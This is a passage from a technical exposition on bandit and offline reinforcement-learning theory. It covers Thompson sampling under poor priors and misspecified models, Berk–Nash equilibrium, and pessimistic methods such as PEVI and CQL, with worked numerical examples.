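When ζ is unknown, Li and Yang run the algorithm in stages. The assumed ζ starts at 1 and halves at each stage, and each stage lasts 1/ζ² episodes, where ζ is the assumed value. After each stage, the agent compares the average reward it received with the average from the previous stage. As long as the assumed ζ is at or above the true one, the two averages should differ by no more than a constant times ζ. If they differ by more, the agent returns to the previous stage's policy and keeps it for all remaining episodes. The regret is of the same order as with a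 known ζ, but the agent stops learning once it returns to the earlier policy, so it could not respond if the environment later changed.

Banerjee and Gopalan also extend their ranking condition to MDPs, for an agent that learns from episodes collected by a fixed policy. The agent fits action values by least squares, working backward from the last step. The condition is that the fit at each step ranks the best action first in every state whenever the fit for the next step does. If it holds, the agent learns a near-optimal policy with enough data, however inaccurate the fitted values are.

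## Thompson sampling when no candidate model is true

A Thompson sampling agent acts on a model drawn at random from its posterior, so it is neither optimistic nor pessimistic. It tries each action with probability equal to its belief that the action is best, which is called probability matching.

Suppose again that arm A has succeeded in 240 of 400 trials and arm B has failed in all four of its trials. If the agent started with a uniform prior on each success rate, it now gives B about a 1% chance of being the better arm, so it tries B about once in a hundred rounds. A greedy agent would never go back to B, and a UCB agent would try it at once.

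Thompson sampling has no separate exploration bonus, so its exploration depends entirely on the posterior. Even with a correct linear model, the agent can explore too little, as in the three-arm example. The posterior can also be wrong because the prior gave the true model too little weight, or because the true model was never a candidate. More data can correct for a poor prior, though sometimes very slowly, but it cannot lead the posterior to the true model if the class excludes it.

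### A poor prior over the right models

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, studied the smallest case, with two arms and two models, one of them true. Let p be the prior weight on the true model. The worst-case regret over T rounds is of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the regret is 1,000 for p = 0.01 and 10 for p = 0.99. Liu and Li proved matching lower bounds for both cases, with the bound for small p holding when T is at least 1/p.

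One hard problem for a poor prior has two arms and two candidate models. Arm 2 succeeds half the time under both models, while arm 1 succeeds with probability 1/2 + h under the true model and 1/2 − h under the false one. The agent can tell the models apart only by trying arm 1, which at first it does in just a fraction p of rounds. It needs about 1/h² trials of arm 1, which take about 1/(ph²) rounds. It loses about h per round, so its total loss is about 1/(ph). This total grows as h shrinks, but the loss over T rounds can never exceed hT. The two quantities both equal √(T/p) when h = 1/√(pT).

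The proof uses the fact that, if the true model is in the class, Bayesian updating keeps the expected value of one over its posterior weight constant from round to round. The chance of this weight ever falling to a tenth of its starting value is therefore at most one in ten. Bad luck can make the agent doubt the true model, but seldom by much. This bound doesn't apply to any candidate when all of them are wrong.

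Other algorithms that start from prior weights are also sensitive to them. Liu and Li note that EXP4, which treats each model as an adviser and uses the prior as the advisers' initial weights, has the same worst-case dependence on p, up to logarithmic factors.

With many candidate models, the weight on a single one is a crude measure of how good a prior is. Another measure is the distance between the agent's prior and the distribution its problems come from. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) reports a result of this kind by Simchowitz and colleagues from 2021. If the two distributions differ by v in total variation, meaning that the probabilities they give any event differ by at most v, the average loss per round over T rounds can rise by an amount of order vT. Roughly, the wrong prior slightly changes the choice in each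 round, and each changed choice affects the data behind all later ones. With v = 0.0001 and 1,000 rounds, the added loss is up to about 0.1 per round, ignoring constants.

Cai and colleagues measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D from the true prior to the agent's prior for each arm. For K independent arms with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

average regret per round ≤ √(K ln K / (2T)) + √(KD/2).

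The average here is over problems drawn from the true prior. Suppose half of all arms are good and the agent's prior puts the share at 43%, so D is about 0.01. With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the first term is 0.034 and the second is 0.22. As T increases, the first term shrinks and the second stays the same. The earlier penalty grows with T, but the two bounds do not conflict, because D can be large when v is small.

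### Arms that the agent almost never tries

An example from Cai and colleagues shows how a prior can cause lasting harm. Some arms are safe and succeed half the time. Each of the other, risky arms is equally likely to have a success rate of 3/4 or 1/4. The agent knows which arms are risky and what the possible rates are, but its prior gives each risky arm only a 1/T² chance of having the higher rate.

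Suppose an agent chooses between a safe arm and a risky arm for 1,000 rounds. It tries the risky arm only if it draws a model in which that arm is good, and the probability of drawing such a model is one in a million per round. The chance that it ever tries the risky arm is about 0.1%. If the risky arm is in fact good, the agent loses 0.25 in almost every round.

The example is extreme because D for the risky arm is about 6.2, which puts the upper bound on regret above 1 and makes it uninformative. The prior also gets worse as the horizon grows. With a fixed prior weight of one in a million, the agent would try the risky arm after about a million rounds on average and could then begin to correct its belief. This is why standard theorems can guarantee vanishing average regret for Thompson sampling while worst-case results show a persistent loss. The theorems fix the problem and let T grow,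 whereas the worst-case results choose a new problem for each T.

The same mechanism makes a good prior valuable. Suppose a news site has 1,000 articles to recommend over 10,000 rounds, and the headlines correctly reduce the plausible candidates to 20. The general bound on average regret is 0.59 per round. A bound that counts only the articles with more than a 1/T chance of being best, plus a small term for the rest, is 0.18. An agent that gave every article a minimum number of trials would lose much of this advantage.

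Cai and colleagues' general bound also covers models that are wrong in other ways. For these models, the bound replaces D with the excess prediction loss, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions of an arm's whole sequence of T outcomes. When the prior is wrong but the class contains the true model, the excess loss is at most D, however long the sequence, because the predictions improve as data come in. The excess loss keeps growing if the class excludes the truth, because the predictions stay wrong. With two arms and an excess loss of only 0.001 per outcome, the penalty reaches 1, the largest possible loss, after 1,000 rounds.

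In *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved a similar bound for contextual bandits. In their experiments, agents whose models had lower prediction loss also had lower regret.

### Errors in computing the posterior

The exact posterior often takes too long to compute, so many agents sample from an approximation. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) showed that regret can be linear even if the approximation error, measured by α-divergence, stays below an arbitrarily small limit in every round. The α-divergences are a family of distances that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions.

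An agent that samples from an approximate posterior can fail by exploring too much. Suppose 95% of its draws come from the exact posterior and 5% from models in which the worse arm is best. The divergence from the posterior to the approximation is then at most −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, but the agent chooses the worse arm in at least 5% of rounds, however long it runs.

An approximate posterior can also make the agent explore too little. Suppose the exact posterior gives arm 1 a 5% chance of being better, and the approximation leaves out all the models in which it is. The divergence in the other direction is again about 0.05. If the results of arm 2 carry no information about the difference between the arms, the exact posterior probability stays at 5%, and the agent never tries arm 1.

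Phan and colleagues also ran simulations with less contrived errors. Arm 1 had a mean of 0.6 and arm 2 a mean of 0.5, but the prior means were 0.1 and 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Once the agent has learned that arm 2's mean is 0.5, exact Thompson sampling tries arm 1 in about 21% of rounds. An approximation with 0.3 times the correct standard deviation tries it in about 0.4% of rounds, and one with 4.5 times in about 43%. Over 100 rounds, both approximations had higher regret than exact sampling.

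Random trials can repair some cases of underexploration. If the agent picks a random arm with probability 1/t in round t, it makes only about 14 such picks in a million rounds, but the number grows without limit. Phan and colleagues prove that this is enough for the posterior to concentrate on the best arm and for the average regret to go to zero. The result holds under any fixed limit on the error in approximating the posterior, provided that the error can cause too little exploration but not too much. The proof assumes that the model class contains the true model.

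### Two arms and two wrong models

When no candidate model is true, Thompson sampling can have linear regret even with an exact posterior. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyzes Thompson sampling with two arms and two models, M1 and M2, neither of which has to be true. If M1 predicts a higher reward for arm 1 and M2 predicts a higher reward for arm 2, an agent that gives M1 a weight of w plays arm 1 with probability w and arm 2 with probability 1 − w.

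Each reward changes the log-odds, ln(w/(1 − w)), by the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that M1 and M2 gave to that reward. The drift Δᵢ is the average change when the agent plays arm i. (Earlier sections used Δ for an arm's gap.) It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of M2 from the true rewards of arm i, minus that of M1. For normal rewards with variance 1,

Δᵢ = ½[(M2's error on arm i)² − (M1's error on arm i)²].

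A positive drift means M1 fits that arm better, so playing the arm tends to raise M1's weight. The signs of the two drifts determine the long-run behavior. In the examples below, arm 1 has a true mean of 1 and arm 2 has a true mean of 0.5.

| Regime | M1's predictions | M2's predictions | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Long-run beliefs | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.24 | −0.04 | M1 or M2, by chance | 0 or 0.5 |
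| Uniform dominance | 1.5, 1.2 | 0.7, 0.8 | −0.08 | −0.20 | M2 | 0.5 |
| Self-defeating | 2.0, 0.5 | 0.8, 1.5 | −0.48 | 0.50 | never settle | about 0.245 |

In the self-confirming example, each model fits the arm it recommends better than the other model does. Playing arm 1 therefore strengthens M1, which leads to more plays of arm 1, and likewise for arm 2 and M2. If w is the weight on M1, the average change in the log-odds of M1 is 0.24w − 0.04(1 − w), which is zero at w = 1/7. Beliefs tend to move toward M1 when w is above 1/7 and toward M2 when it is below. The agent almost surely becomes certain of one of the models, and which one depends on early luck.

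If the agent settles on M2, it plays arm 2 forever and loses 0.5 per round. M2 predicts 0.3 for arm 1 when the truth is 1, but the agent no longer plays arm 1, so it does not discover the error. Approximating the log-odds as a continuous random process, we estimate that an agent that starts with equal weights settles on M2 roughly one time in ten, and one that starts with w = 1/7 roughly four times in ten.

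Occasional random trials, which repaired the approximate posteriors, do not help here. Each play of arm 2 adds evidence for M2, so the agent would move away from M2 only if arm 1 made up more than 1/7 of all plays. An agent that explores by picking an arm at random would have to do so in more than 2/7 of rounds. If it kept exploring at that rate after settling on M1, it would lose at least 0.07 per round.

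This outcome is possible even when one candidate is nearly perfect. Suppose M1 predicts 1 and 0.49, so that its only error is 0.01 on arm 2, while M2 predicts 0.3 and 0.5. M2 is exactly right about arm 2, so the drift on that arm is still slightly negative and the agent can end up losing 0.5 per round. But starting from equal weights, the chance of this is well under one in a thousand. A smaller approximation error makes the bad outcome rarer but does not reduce the loss per round when it happens.

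Under uniform dominance, one model fits both arms better, and the posterior concentrates on it from any starting point. Dai and colleagues list the regret in this regime as zero, which is true only if that model ranks the better arm first. In the table, M1 ranks the arms correctly, but M2 has the smaller error on both and ranks them wrongly, so the agent is certain to lose 0.5 per round in the long run.

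### Beliefs that never settle

In the self-defeating example, each model greatly overestimates the reward of the arm it predicts is best. When the agent believes M1, it plays arm 1 and gets an average reward of about 1. M1 predicted 2 and M2 predicted 0.8, so the agent shifts its belief to M2 and plays arm 2. The average reward there is 0.5, but M2 predicted 1.5, so the agent returns to M1. With only two candidates, evidence against one is evidence for the other, even if both are badly wrong.

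Dai and colleagues prove that the agent's weight on M1 keeps fluctuating, while the probability distribution of that weight approaches a fixed one. Under that distribution the log-odds do not change on average, so the share s of plays that go to arm 1 satisfies −0.48s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0, which gives s = 0.51. The agent plays arm 2 in the other 49% of rounds and loses about 0.245 per round on average, almost the same as if it chose arms by coin toss.

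The fluctuations do not shrink as data accumulate. Even after many rounds, a typical reward still changes the log-odds by about 1.1, which is enough to move M1's weight from 50% to 75% or 25%.

An agent in this position has the data to discover the problem. After 400 rounds it has played each arm about 200 times, and the two sample means typically differ by about five standard errors. A separate average for each arm would therefore show that arm 1 is better, although the posterior over the two models never does. In the self-confirming example, however, an agent that has settled on the wrong model may have very few results from arm 1 to check.

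An optimistic agent that keeps a set of plausible models would do better in the self-confirming example. While both models remain plausible, the highest predicted reward is 0.9 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2, so the agent plays arm 1. The results support M1, and the agent stays with arm 1 and has no regret unless an unlucky start rules M1 out. Optimism does not help in the self-defeating example, where the agent begins with arm 1, soon rules out M1 and switches to arm 2. If it never readmits a model, it loses 0.5 per round from then on. If it recomputes the set from all its data, M1 eventually becomes plausible again, and the agent alternates between the arms in the same proportions as Thompson sampling.

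### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Economists use Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016, to describe the long-run behavior of agents with wrong models. In such an equilibrium, the agent's actions are optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs give weight only to the pseudo-true models, which are those that best fit the data its actions produce.

Both outcomes of the self-confirming example are equilibria of this kind. An agent that is certain of M2 considers arm 2 better, and M2 fits the data from arm 2 better than M1 does. The same is true of M1 and arm 1. The definition does not limit how wrong the agent may be about the arm it does not play, so an agent in equilibrium can lose 0.5 per round. The definition also does not determine which equilibrium an agent will reach, but under Thompson sampling each one has a probability that depends on the prior and the drifts.

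In the self-defeating example, the agent cannot always play the same arm in equilibrium. If it always played arm 1, its data would favor M2, under which arm 2 is better, and the reverse holds for arm 2. There is an equilibrium in which the agent plays arm 1 in 51% of rounds, so that both models fit equally well, and gives M1 a weight of about 32%, so that it expects the same reward from either arm. In the long run, Thompson sampling also plays arm 1 in 51% of rounds, but its weight on M1 keeps changing, so its long-run outcome is a distribution over beliefs rather than one fixed belief.

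Dai and colleagues apply their results to a monopolist that learns about demand while setting prices. Suppose true demand at price p is 15 − 2p, plus noise. The firm believes demand falls by only 1 per unit of price, and it considers two models, 12 − p and 8 − p. Revenue is highest at a price of 6 under the first model and 4 under the second. At a price of 6, actual demand averages 3, closer to the second model's prediction of 2 than to the first's 6. At a price of 4, it averages 7, closer to the first model's prediction of 8 than to the second's 4. Demand observed at each price therefore favors the model under which the other price is best, so the firm switches between the two prices forever, although true demand never changes. It earns 18 per round at the high price and 28 at the low one, or 23 on average.

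If the firm instead overestimates how much demand falls with price, its beliefs always settle on one of the two models. The outcome also depends on there being only two models. A firm that allowed any intercept and always set the price with the highest expected revenue could settle at a price of 5, where its best-fitting model, 10 − p, predicts demand exactly. This is a Berk–Nash equilibrium and earns 25 per round, compared with 28.1 at the best possible price. According to Dai and colleagues, Frick and others found that such an equilibrium is stable when the range of intercepts is continuous.

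### Larger sets of models

With more than two candidates, some can often be ruled out whatever the agent does. An earlier working paper, *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, 2025), considers models that fit clearly worse than some rival under every action. The total weight on such models falls exponentially with time. Dai calls the remaining models the pseudo-truth set, and beliefs may or may not settle within it.

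Adding a fairly accurate third model to the self-defeating pair can end the cycling, even though none of the three models is true. Suppose M3 predicts 1.1 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, each off by 0.1. M3 fits both arms better than M2, so M2's weight goes to zero. The remaining models, M1 and M3, both recommend arm 1. The agent therefore plays arm 1 almost all the time, the results favor M3 over M1, and the average regret goes to zero.

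The 2026 paper generalizes the drifts to any finite number of models and arms. For each model, a drift vector gives the average change in all the models' log-odds when the agent plays the arm that model recommends. The overall drift is the average of these vectors, weighted by the agent's current beliefs. If no set of weights makes this average zero, at least one model's weight must approach zero. The same test then applies to the remaining models. The process can end with one model or with a group of models among which the agent's beliefs keep moving, and which model or group remains may depend on chance.

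If a balance exists, beliefs may return to it after a disturbance or move further away. With two models, which happens depends on the sign of Δ₁ − Δ₂. This difference is −0.98 in the self-defeating example, where beliefs move back toward w = 0.51, and 0.28 in the self-confirming example, where they move away from w = 1/7. With more models, a matrix of drift differences replaces this number, and the noise must also be small enough relative to the drifts. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so they leave some problems unclassified.

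Dai and colleagues argue that most models in a large set will usually be eliminated. If the drifts are independent random numbers, symmetric around zero, the probability that m models can balance at all is 2^(1−m), which is 1/2 for two models and 1/512 for ten. But in practice candidate models are usually related. The firm's two demand curves shared the same wrong slope, and this error made each of them fail at its own recommended price. A small group of models can also keep cycling after the others are eliminated.

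Dai's simulations for the 2025 paper suggest that an agent's beliefs can also fail to settle with more flexible models. The agent assumed that rewards were a quadratic function of its action, but the true function was either two straight lines joined at a kink or a quadratic with a section around the peak lowered. The most probable parameters did not converge to a single value, and the average regret leveled off at a constant instead of falling to zero.

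## The argument for pessimism when the data are fixed

An agent with a fixed dataset must choose actions using the estimates it already has, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high.

### The selection effect

Suppose a log contains four trials of each of 100 equally good arms, and the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1. Each arm's average then has a standard error of 0.5, and the highest of the 100 averages is typically about 1.25 above the true mean. Each average is an unbiased estimate, but picking an arm because its average is high introduces bias.

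A greedy agent overestimates its reward when the arms are equally good, but it loses nothing. Suppose these arms all have a true mean of 0, and the log also holds 400 trials of another arm with a true mean of 1. In about nine logs out of ten, at least one poor arm has a higher average than the good one, so the greedy agent picks a poor arm and loses 1 unit of expected reward. A pessimist with β = 3.9, the value for 101 arms and δ = 0.05, subtracts 1.95 from each poor arm's average but only 0.195 from the good arm's, so it picks a poor arm in only about two logs out of a million.

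The greedy agent can still choose the wrong arm when it has plenty of data on the better one. Chen and colleagues give an example with two arms whose true means are 1 and 0. The log contains one trial of the worse arm, and all the others are of the better arm. That one result is above 1 about 16% of the time, so the greedy agent's expected loss stays near 0.16 even if the better arm has a billion trials.

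### The pessimist's inequality

As before, let r(a) be half the width of arm a's interval, and suppose every interval contains its arm's true mean μ. Let a be the arm with the highest lower bound and a\* the best arm. Then

μ(a\*) ≤ LCB(a\*) + 2r(a\*) ≤ LCB(a) + 2r(a\*) ≤ μ(a) + 2r(a\*).

The first inequality holds because the best arm's average is at most r(a\*) below its true mean, and the lower bound subtracts another r(a\*). The second holds because the agent chose the arm with the highest lower bound, and the third because a lower bound is never above the true mean. The pessimist therefore loses at most 2r(a\*), the width of the best arm's interval. Jiang and Xie (2025) make the same point in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, that the agent loses at most the amount by which it underestimates the best option.

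The optimist's loss was at most 2r(a), the width of the chosen arm's interval. Online, this bound is useful because each trial of the chosen arm narrows its interval. With a fixed dataset, the intervals don't narrow, and the optimist tends to choose an arm with a wide interval.

In the earlier example, arm A has 400 trials and an average of 0.60, and arm B has four trials and an average of 0.75. With β = 2.716, A's lower bound is 0.464 and B's is −0.608, so the pessimist takes A. The greedy agent and the optimist take B. The table shows how much each agent could lose if A is the better arm, with this log and with a log that has 100 times as many trials of A.

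| Agent | Arm chosen | Bound on the loss | With 400 trials of A | With 40,000 trials of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | B | 2r(B) | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Greedy | B | r(A) + r(B) | 1.49 | 1.37 |
| Pessimist | A | 2r(A) | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so the first two rows guarantee nothing.

If B is the better arm, the pessimist's bound is 2.72, which guarantees nothing either. The pessimist takes A and loses 0.3 if A's true rate is 0.60 and B's is 0.90. But its choice has a true mean of at least 0.464, the highest lower bound in the log. The inequality also holds with any other arm in place of a\*, so the pessimist does nearly as well as every arm that the log covers well.

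### Three sources of loss in an MDP

In an MDP, the agent estimates the value of each action partly from its own estimates of later values, so errors carry over from one step to another. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split the resulting loss into three parts. Let Q̂(s, a) be the agent's estimate for action a in state s at some step. The error ι(s, a) is the expected reward plus the true average of the agent's own value estimate for the next state, minus Q̂(s, a). A negative ι means that the agent overrates the action. If π̂ is the learned policy and π\* the best one, the loss is the sum over all steps of

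−E_π̂[ι] + E_π\*[ι] + E_π\*[Q̂(s, π\*) − Q̂(s, π̂)],

where E_π averages over the states and actions that policy π visits.

Jin and colleagues call the first term spurious correlation. It measures how much the agent overrates the actions its own policy takes. The policy and the errors come from the same data, so the policy tends to favor overrated actions, which is the selection effect again. The second term, intrinsic uncertainty, measures how much the agent underrates the actions of the best policy. The best policy does not depend on the data, so in a bandit where the agent estimates each action's value by its average observed reward, this term's expected value is zero. The third term, optimization error, is never positive if the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate.

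Suppose the true means of A and B are 0.60 and 0.50. The three terms are then as follows.

| Term | Greedy agent, takes B | Pessimist, takes A |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 0.25 | −0.136 |
| Intrinsic uncertainty | 0 | 0.136 |
| Optimization error | −0.15 | 0 |
| Loss | 0.10 | 0 |

Pessimism makes the agent underrate every action, which increases the second term but keeps the first from ever being positive.

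The selection effect can mislead an agent even when the rewards have no noise. *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary society in which only people who end up in a good state get a reward, and good deeds make this more likely. In a small sample, some people behave badly and still end well. A robot that ignores its uncertainty could learn from them to behave badly, even though the only randomness is in how people move between states.

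### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), is close to UCB-VI with the sign of the bonus reversed. It runs once through the steps of an episode, from the last step H back to the first, and sets the value after the last step to zero. At each step h it does the following:

1. For every state and action, estimate the reward plus the average value of the next state.
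2. Compute a penalty Γ(s, a) for each estimate. With high probability, every estimate must be within its penalty of the true average.
3. Subtract the penalty from the estimate.
4. Cap the result at H − h + 1, the most reward that can remain, and raise it to zero if it is negative.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the state's value when planning the step before.

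With these penalties, ι lies between 0 and 2Γ. The first and third terms of the loss cannot be positive, so the total loss is at most 2Γ summed along the path of the best policy. In a bandit, this is the bound 2r(a\*).

The robot in the earlier example can earn 0.3 by working at its dock, or walk two steps to a storeroom and pick an item there. Suppose its log holds four picks with an average reward of 0.6, the penalty is 0.8/√N for N picks, and the other penalties are close to zero. PEVI values the storeroom at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, carries that value back to the first step, and keeps the robot at the dock. If the log held 16 picks with the same average, the value would be 0.4 and the robot would walk to the storeroom. If picking really does earn 0.6, staying at the dock loses 0.3 per episode, and the robot never learns this because it collects no new picks.

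When there are too many states to count visits, Jin and colleagues use linear features φ and the penalty

Γ(s, a) = β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the logged data for that step. LinUCB has a bonus of the same form. With one feature per state-action pair, the penalty reduces to β/√(N + 1). The multiplier β is of order dH for d features, apart from a logarithmic factor.

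If the log covers the best policy well, the loss is of order d^(3/2)H²/√K for K logged episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with d = 10 features and H = 20 steps, the bound falls to one unit per episode, out of a possible 20, after about 160 million episodes. If the best policy uses only a few directions in feature space, the factor d^(3/2) becomes d, and about 16 million episodes are enough. Jin and colleagues also prove a worst-case lower bound that matches their guarantee up to factors of d and H.

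Chen and colleagues describe VI-LCB, a version for discounted MDPs that repeats the pessimistic update many times instead of working backward from a last step.

PEVI's guarantee allows the data collectors to choose actions in any way, even by changing their policy as they learn. But given the recorded state and action, the reward and next state must follow the MDP's own probabilities. This condition would fail if, for example, warehouse workers used the hard grip only on boxes that looked dry and the log did not record dampness. The hard grip's average reward would then be too high for ordinary boxes, and a penalty based on the number of trials would not correct it.

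### Covering one good policy

The pessimist's loss depends only on how well the log covers the best arm, however many poor arms there are and however little data each of them has. Chen and colleagues measure this coverage by C, which is 1 divided by the best arm's share of the log. For k arms and N trials, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

4√(C log(4k/δ)/N),

provided N is at least 8C log(2/δ). If the best of 100 arms makes up a tenth of the trials, C is 10, and with δ = 0.05 the bound is 0.38 after 10,000 trials and 0.038 after a million. The agent needs to know neither C nor which arm is best.

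In an MDP, C is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy visits the pair to how often the pair appears in the log. If the best policy uses the soft grip with a worn gripper 20% of the time, but that pair makes up only 2% of the log, C is at least 10. The best policy's behavior has to appear in the log, but this is a much weaker condition than all-policy coverage, which limits the same ratio for every policy the agent might consider.

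All-policy coverage can be impossible. Jiang and Xie describe a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to its own state. With 20 left-or-right turns there are about a million sequences, so under any log at least one policy has a ratio of a million or more. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, makes a similar point about Go, where some policy can reach almost any position. Greedy methods need all-policy coverage because the selection effect could lead them to any badly covered policy, and we can't tell in advance which one.

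Coverage requires the log to contain the states and actions that the best policy visits, but not whole episodes of that policy. Suppose there is only one state, and each logged episode consists of 20 random choices between two actions. A given sequence of 20 actions appears in about one episode in a million, but each action makes up half the data, so C is at most 2. This is why methods for MDPs can do much better than importance sampling, which estimates a policy's value by reweighting whole logged episodes.

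If C is close to 1, the log comes from near-expert behavior, and imitating it may be enough. Otherwise, a pessimistic agent can do much better than the policy that produced the log. An agent that copied the bandit log above would choose a poor arm 90% of the time, whereas a pessimistic agent with a million trials picks an arm within 0.038 of the best. If the log does not cover the best policy at all, the same guarantee applies to any policy it does cover.

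### Penalized models and conservative values

MOPO and MOReL, two well-known algorithms from 2020, apply pessimism with neural networks. MOPO trains several models of the environment on the log and plans in a simulation built from them. It subtracts a penalty from each simulated reward, which is larger where the models' predictions are less certain. MOReL also learns several models, but it divides states and actions into known and unknown by how closely the models agree. In its simulation, taking an unknown action ends the episode with a very low reward. A robot using MOReL would therefore plan routes that avoid an aisle that never appears in its log, even if the aisle is a shortcut.

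Conservative Q-learning (CQL) needs no model of the environment. While it fits action values to the log, it pushes down the values of actions the policy might take and pushes up the values of actions that appear in the log. In a simple bandit version that gives the k arms equal weight, an arm's fitted value is

sample mean − α(1/(k × the arm's share of the log) − 1),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.01, A's value is 0.605 and B's is 0.255, so the agent takes A, like the pessimist with confidence bounds.

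Now suppose both arms have 100 times as many trials and the same averages. The lower confidence bounds are now 0.586 for A and 0.614 for B, so an agent that uses those bounds switches to B. The shares have not changed, so the CQL agent still takes A unless its designer reduces α as the data grow. A rare action can have plenty of data in a large log, but a penalty based on shares does not reflect this.

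With neural networks, the hard part is finding a penalty at least as large as the error. Deng and colleagues train several value networks and subtract a multiple of the standard deviation of their predictions. This spread is unreliable early in training because the networks start from random weights, so their algorithm, SCORE, also rewards the policy for imitating the log at first and gradually removes this reward. They report that SCORE matched or exceeded the best earlier results on a standard benchmark, D4RL, and ran about three times as fast as the previous best method. They attribute the failures of earlier uncertainty-based methods to poor uncertainty estimates.

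Jiang and Xie describe a common shortcut that treats the last layer of a neural network as linear features and computes PEVI's penalty from them. The theoretical guarantee no longer applies, because the formula assumes fixed features but the network learned its features from the same data.

### Choosing the best worst case

An agent can also apply pessimism to whole models, without a penalty for each action. It keeps every model that fits the log nearly as well as the best-fitting one, and chooses the policy whose lowest value under those models is highest. Suppose a log is consistent with the gripper wearing either slowly or quickly, and was collected with a policy that uses the hard grip until the gripper is worn and the soft grip afterwards.

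| Policy | Value if wear is slow | Value if wear is fast | Worst value | Worst change from the logged policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hard | 80 | 40 | 40 | −15 |
| Hard until worn, then soft | 75 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Always soft | 60 | 60 | 60 | −15 |

The pessimist always grips softly, which guarantees 60. If wear is slow, it does 15 worse than the policy that produced its data. Jiang and Xie describe a variant that instead maximizes the worst-case improvement over a reference policy. With the logged policy as the reference, the agent in the table keeps that policy. This variant never does worse than the reference as long as the true model is among the candidates, because keeping the reference guarantees an improvement of zero.

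The same idea works with value functions in place of models. For each policy, the agent keeps the value functions that are nearly consistent with the logged rewards and next states, and judges the policy by the lowest starting value among them. This can require less coverage than PEVI does. Suppose a policy meets two situations equally often, with features (1, 1) and (1, −1). Data with features near (1, 0) are almost no help in estimating the difference between the two situations, so PEVI would penalize both heavily. But the average of the two feature vectors is (1, 0), so the same data can be enough to estimate the policy's overall value.

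Searching over all policies this way usually takes too long. PSPI, an algorithm from 2021, instead alternates between finding the lowest plausible value function for its current policy and shifting probability toward the actions to which this function assigns higher values. After many rounds, it runs each episode with a policy picked at random from those it has produced. The first step is still hard to carry out with neural networks.

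### What each method assumes about its model class

Realizability is often not enough for these methods. Jiang and Xie recall a 1996 example in which repeated least-squares fits diverge with unlimited data and a single feature, although the true value function is exactly linear in that feature. The target for each fit is the reward plus the previous fit's value for the next state, and this target can lie outside the function class.

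Bellman completeness rules this out. It requires that the class also contain each of its functions' targets, where a function's target is the expected reward plus the average value the function gives to the next state. Adding functions to a class cannot break realizability, but it can break completeness, because the new functions' targets may lie outside the class.

PEVI needs an even stronger condition. Subtracting the penalty can take an estimate outside the class, so the class must contain the target for every value function, including those outside the class. With linear features, this means that the rewards and transition probabilities themselves must be linear in the features, which is the definition of a linear MDP.

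| Method | What its guarantee assumes |
|---|---|
| VI-LCB | finitely many states and actions, with a separate estimate for each pair |
| PEVI | the class contains the target for every value function, and the penalties cover the error everywhere |
| MOPO and MOReL | the uncertainty estimate is high wherever the learned model is inaccurate |
| CQL | in its basic form, a separate value for each state and action |
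| Lowest plausible model | the true transition probabilities are among the candidates |
| Lowest plausible value function | the class contains the true value function of every policy considered, and is complete for the policy used as the comparison |
| PSPI | the class is complete for every policy considered |

Che lists combinations of assumptions under which offline learning is feasible, meaning that the data needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It is feasible in a linear MDP when the data cover a single good policy. If the function class is only known to contain the value function of one well-covered policy, some problems are infeasible for every algorithm, pessimistic or not. Coverage of all policies and exact value functions for every policy are enough if the log records whole episodes, but not if it consists of separate transitions.

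## Whether fixed data require pessimism

The pessimist's loss is at most the width of the best arm's interval. This bound is useful only if the log contains plenty of data on the best arm, and some logs contain thousands of trials of poor arms and only a handful of the best one. Xiao and colleagues asked whether pessimism is still the right choice when the agent does not know which kind of log it has. They compared all rules that pick the arm with the largest sample mean plus α/√n, from pessimism (α = −β) to optimism (α = β).

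### The worst case

Researchers often compare algorithms by their largest loss on any problem. An algorithm is minimax optimal if no other algorithm's largest loss is smaller, usually ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of trials of each arm and let the true means take any values between 0 and 1. They prove that every algorithm's largest loss is at least of order 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of trials of the least-tried arm.

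Suppose a log has a million trials of arm A, which put its mean at 0.5, but only four trials of arm B. B's true mean is either 0.875 or 0.125, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the average of B's four trials has a standard error of 0.5. Whatever rule the agent uses, and however many more trials of A are in the log, in at least one of the two cases it picks the wrong arm in at least 23% of logs. In that case it loses at least 0.085 in reward on average.

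Xiao and colleagues also prove that every rule in their family comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. When all the intervals contain the true means, the agent overrates its chosen arm and underrates the best arm by at most half an interval's width each. The adjustment α/√n can add at most another half-width for each of these two arms. The loss is therefore at most four half-widths of the widest interval, or 4β/√n_min, whatever the sign of α. The guarantee would hold even if the agent chose at random, for each arm, whether to raise or lower its estimate.

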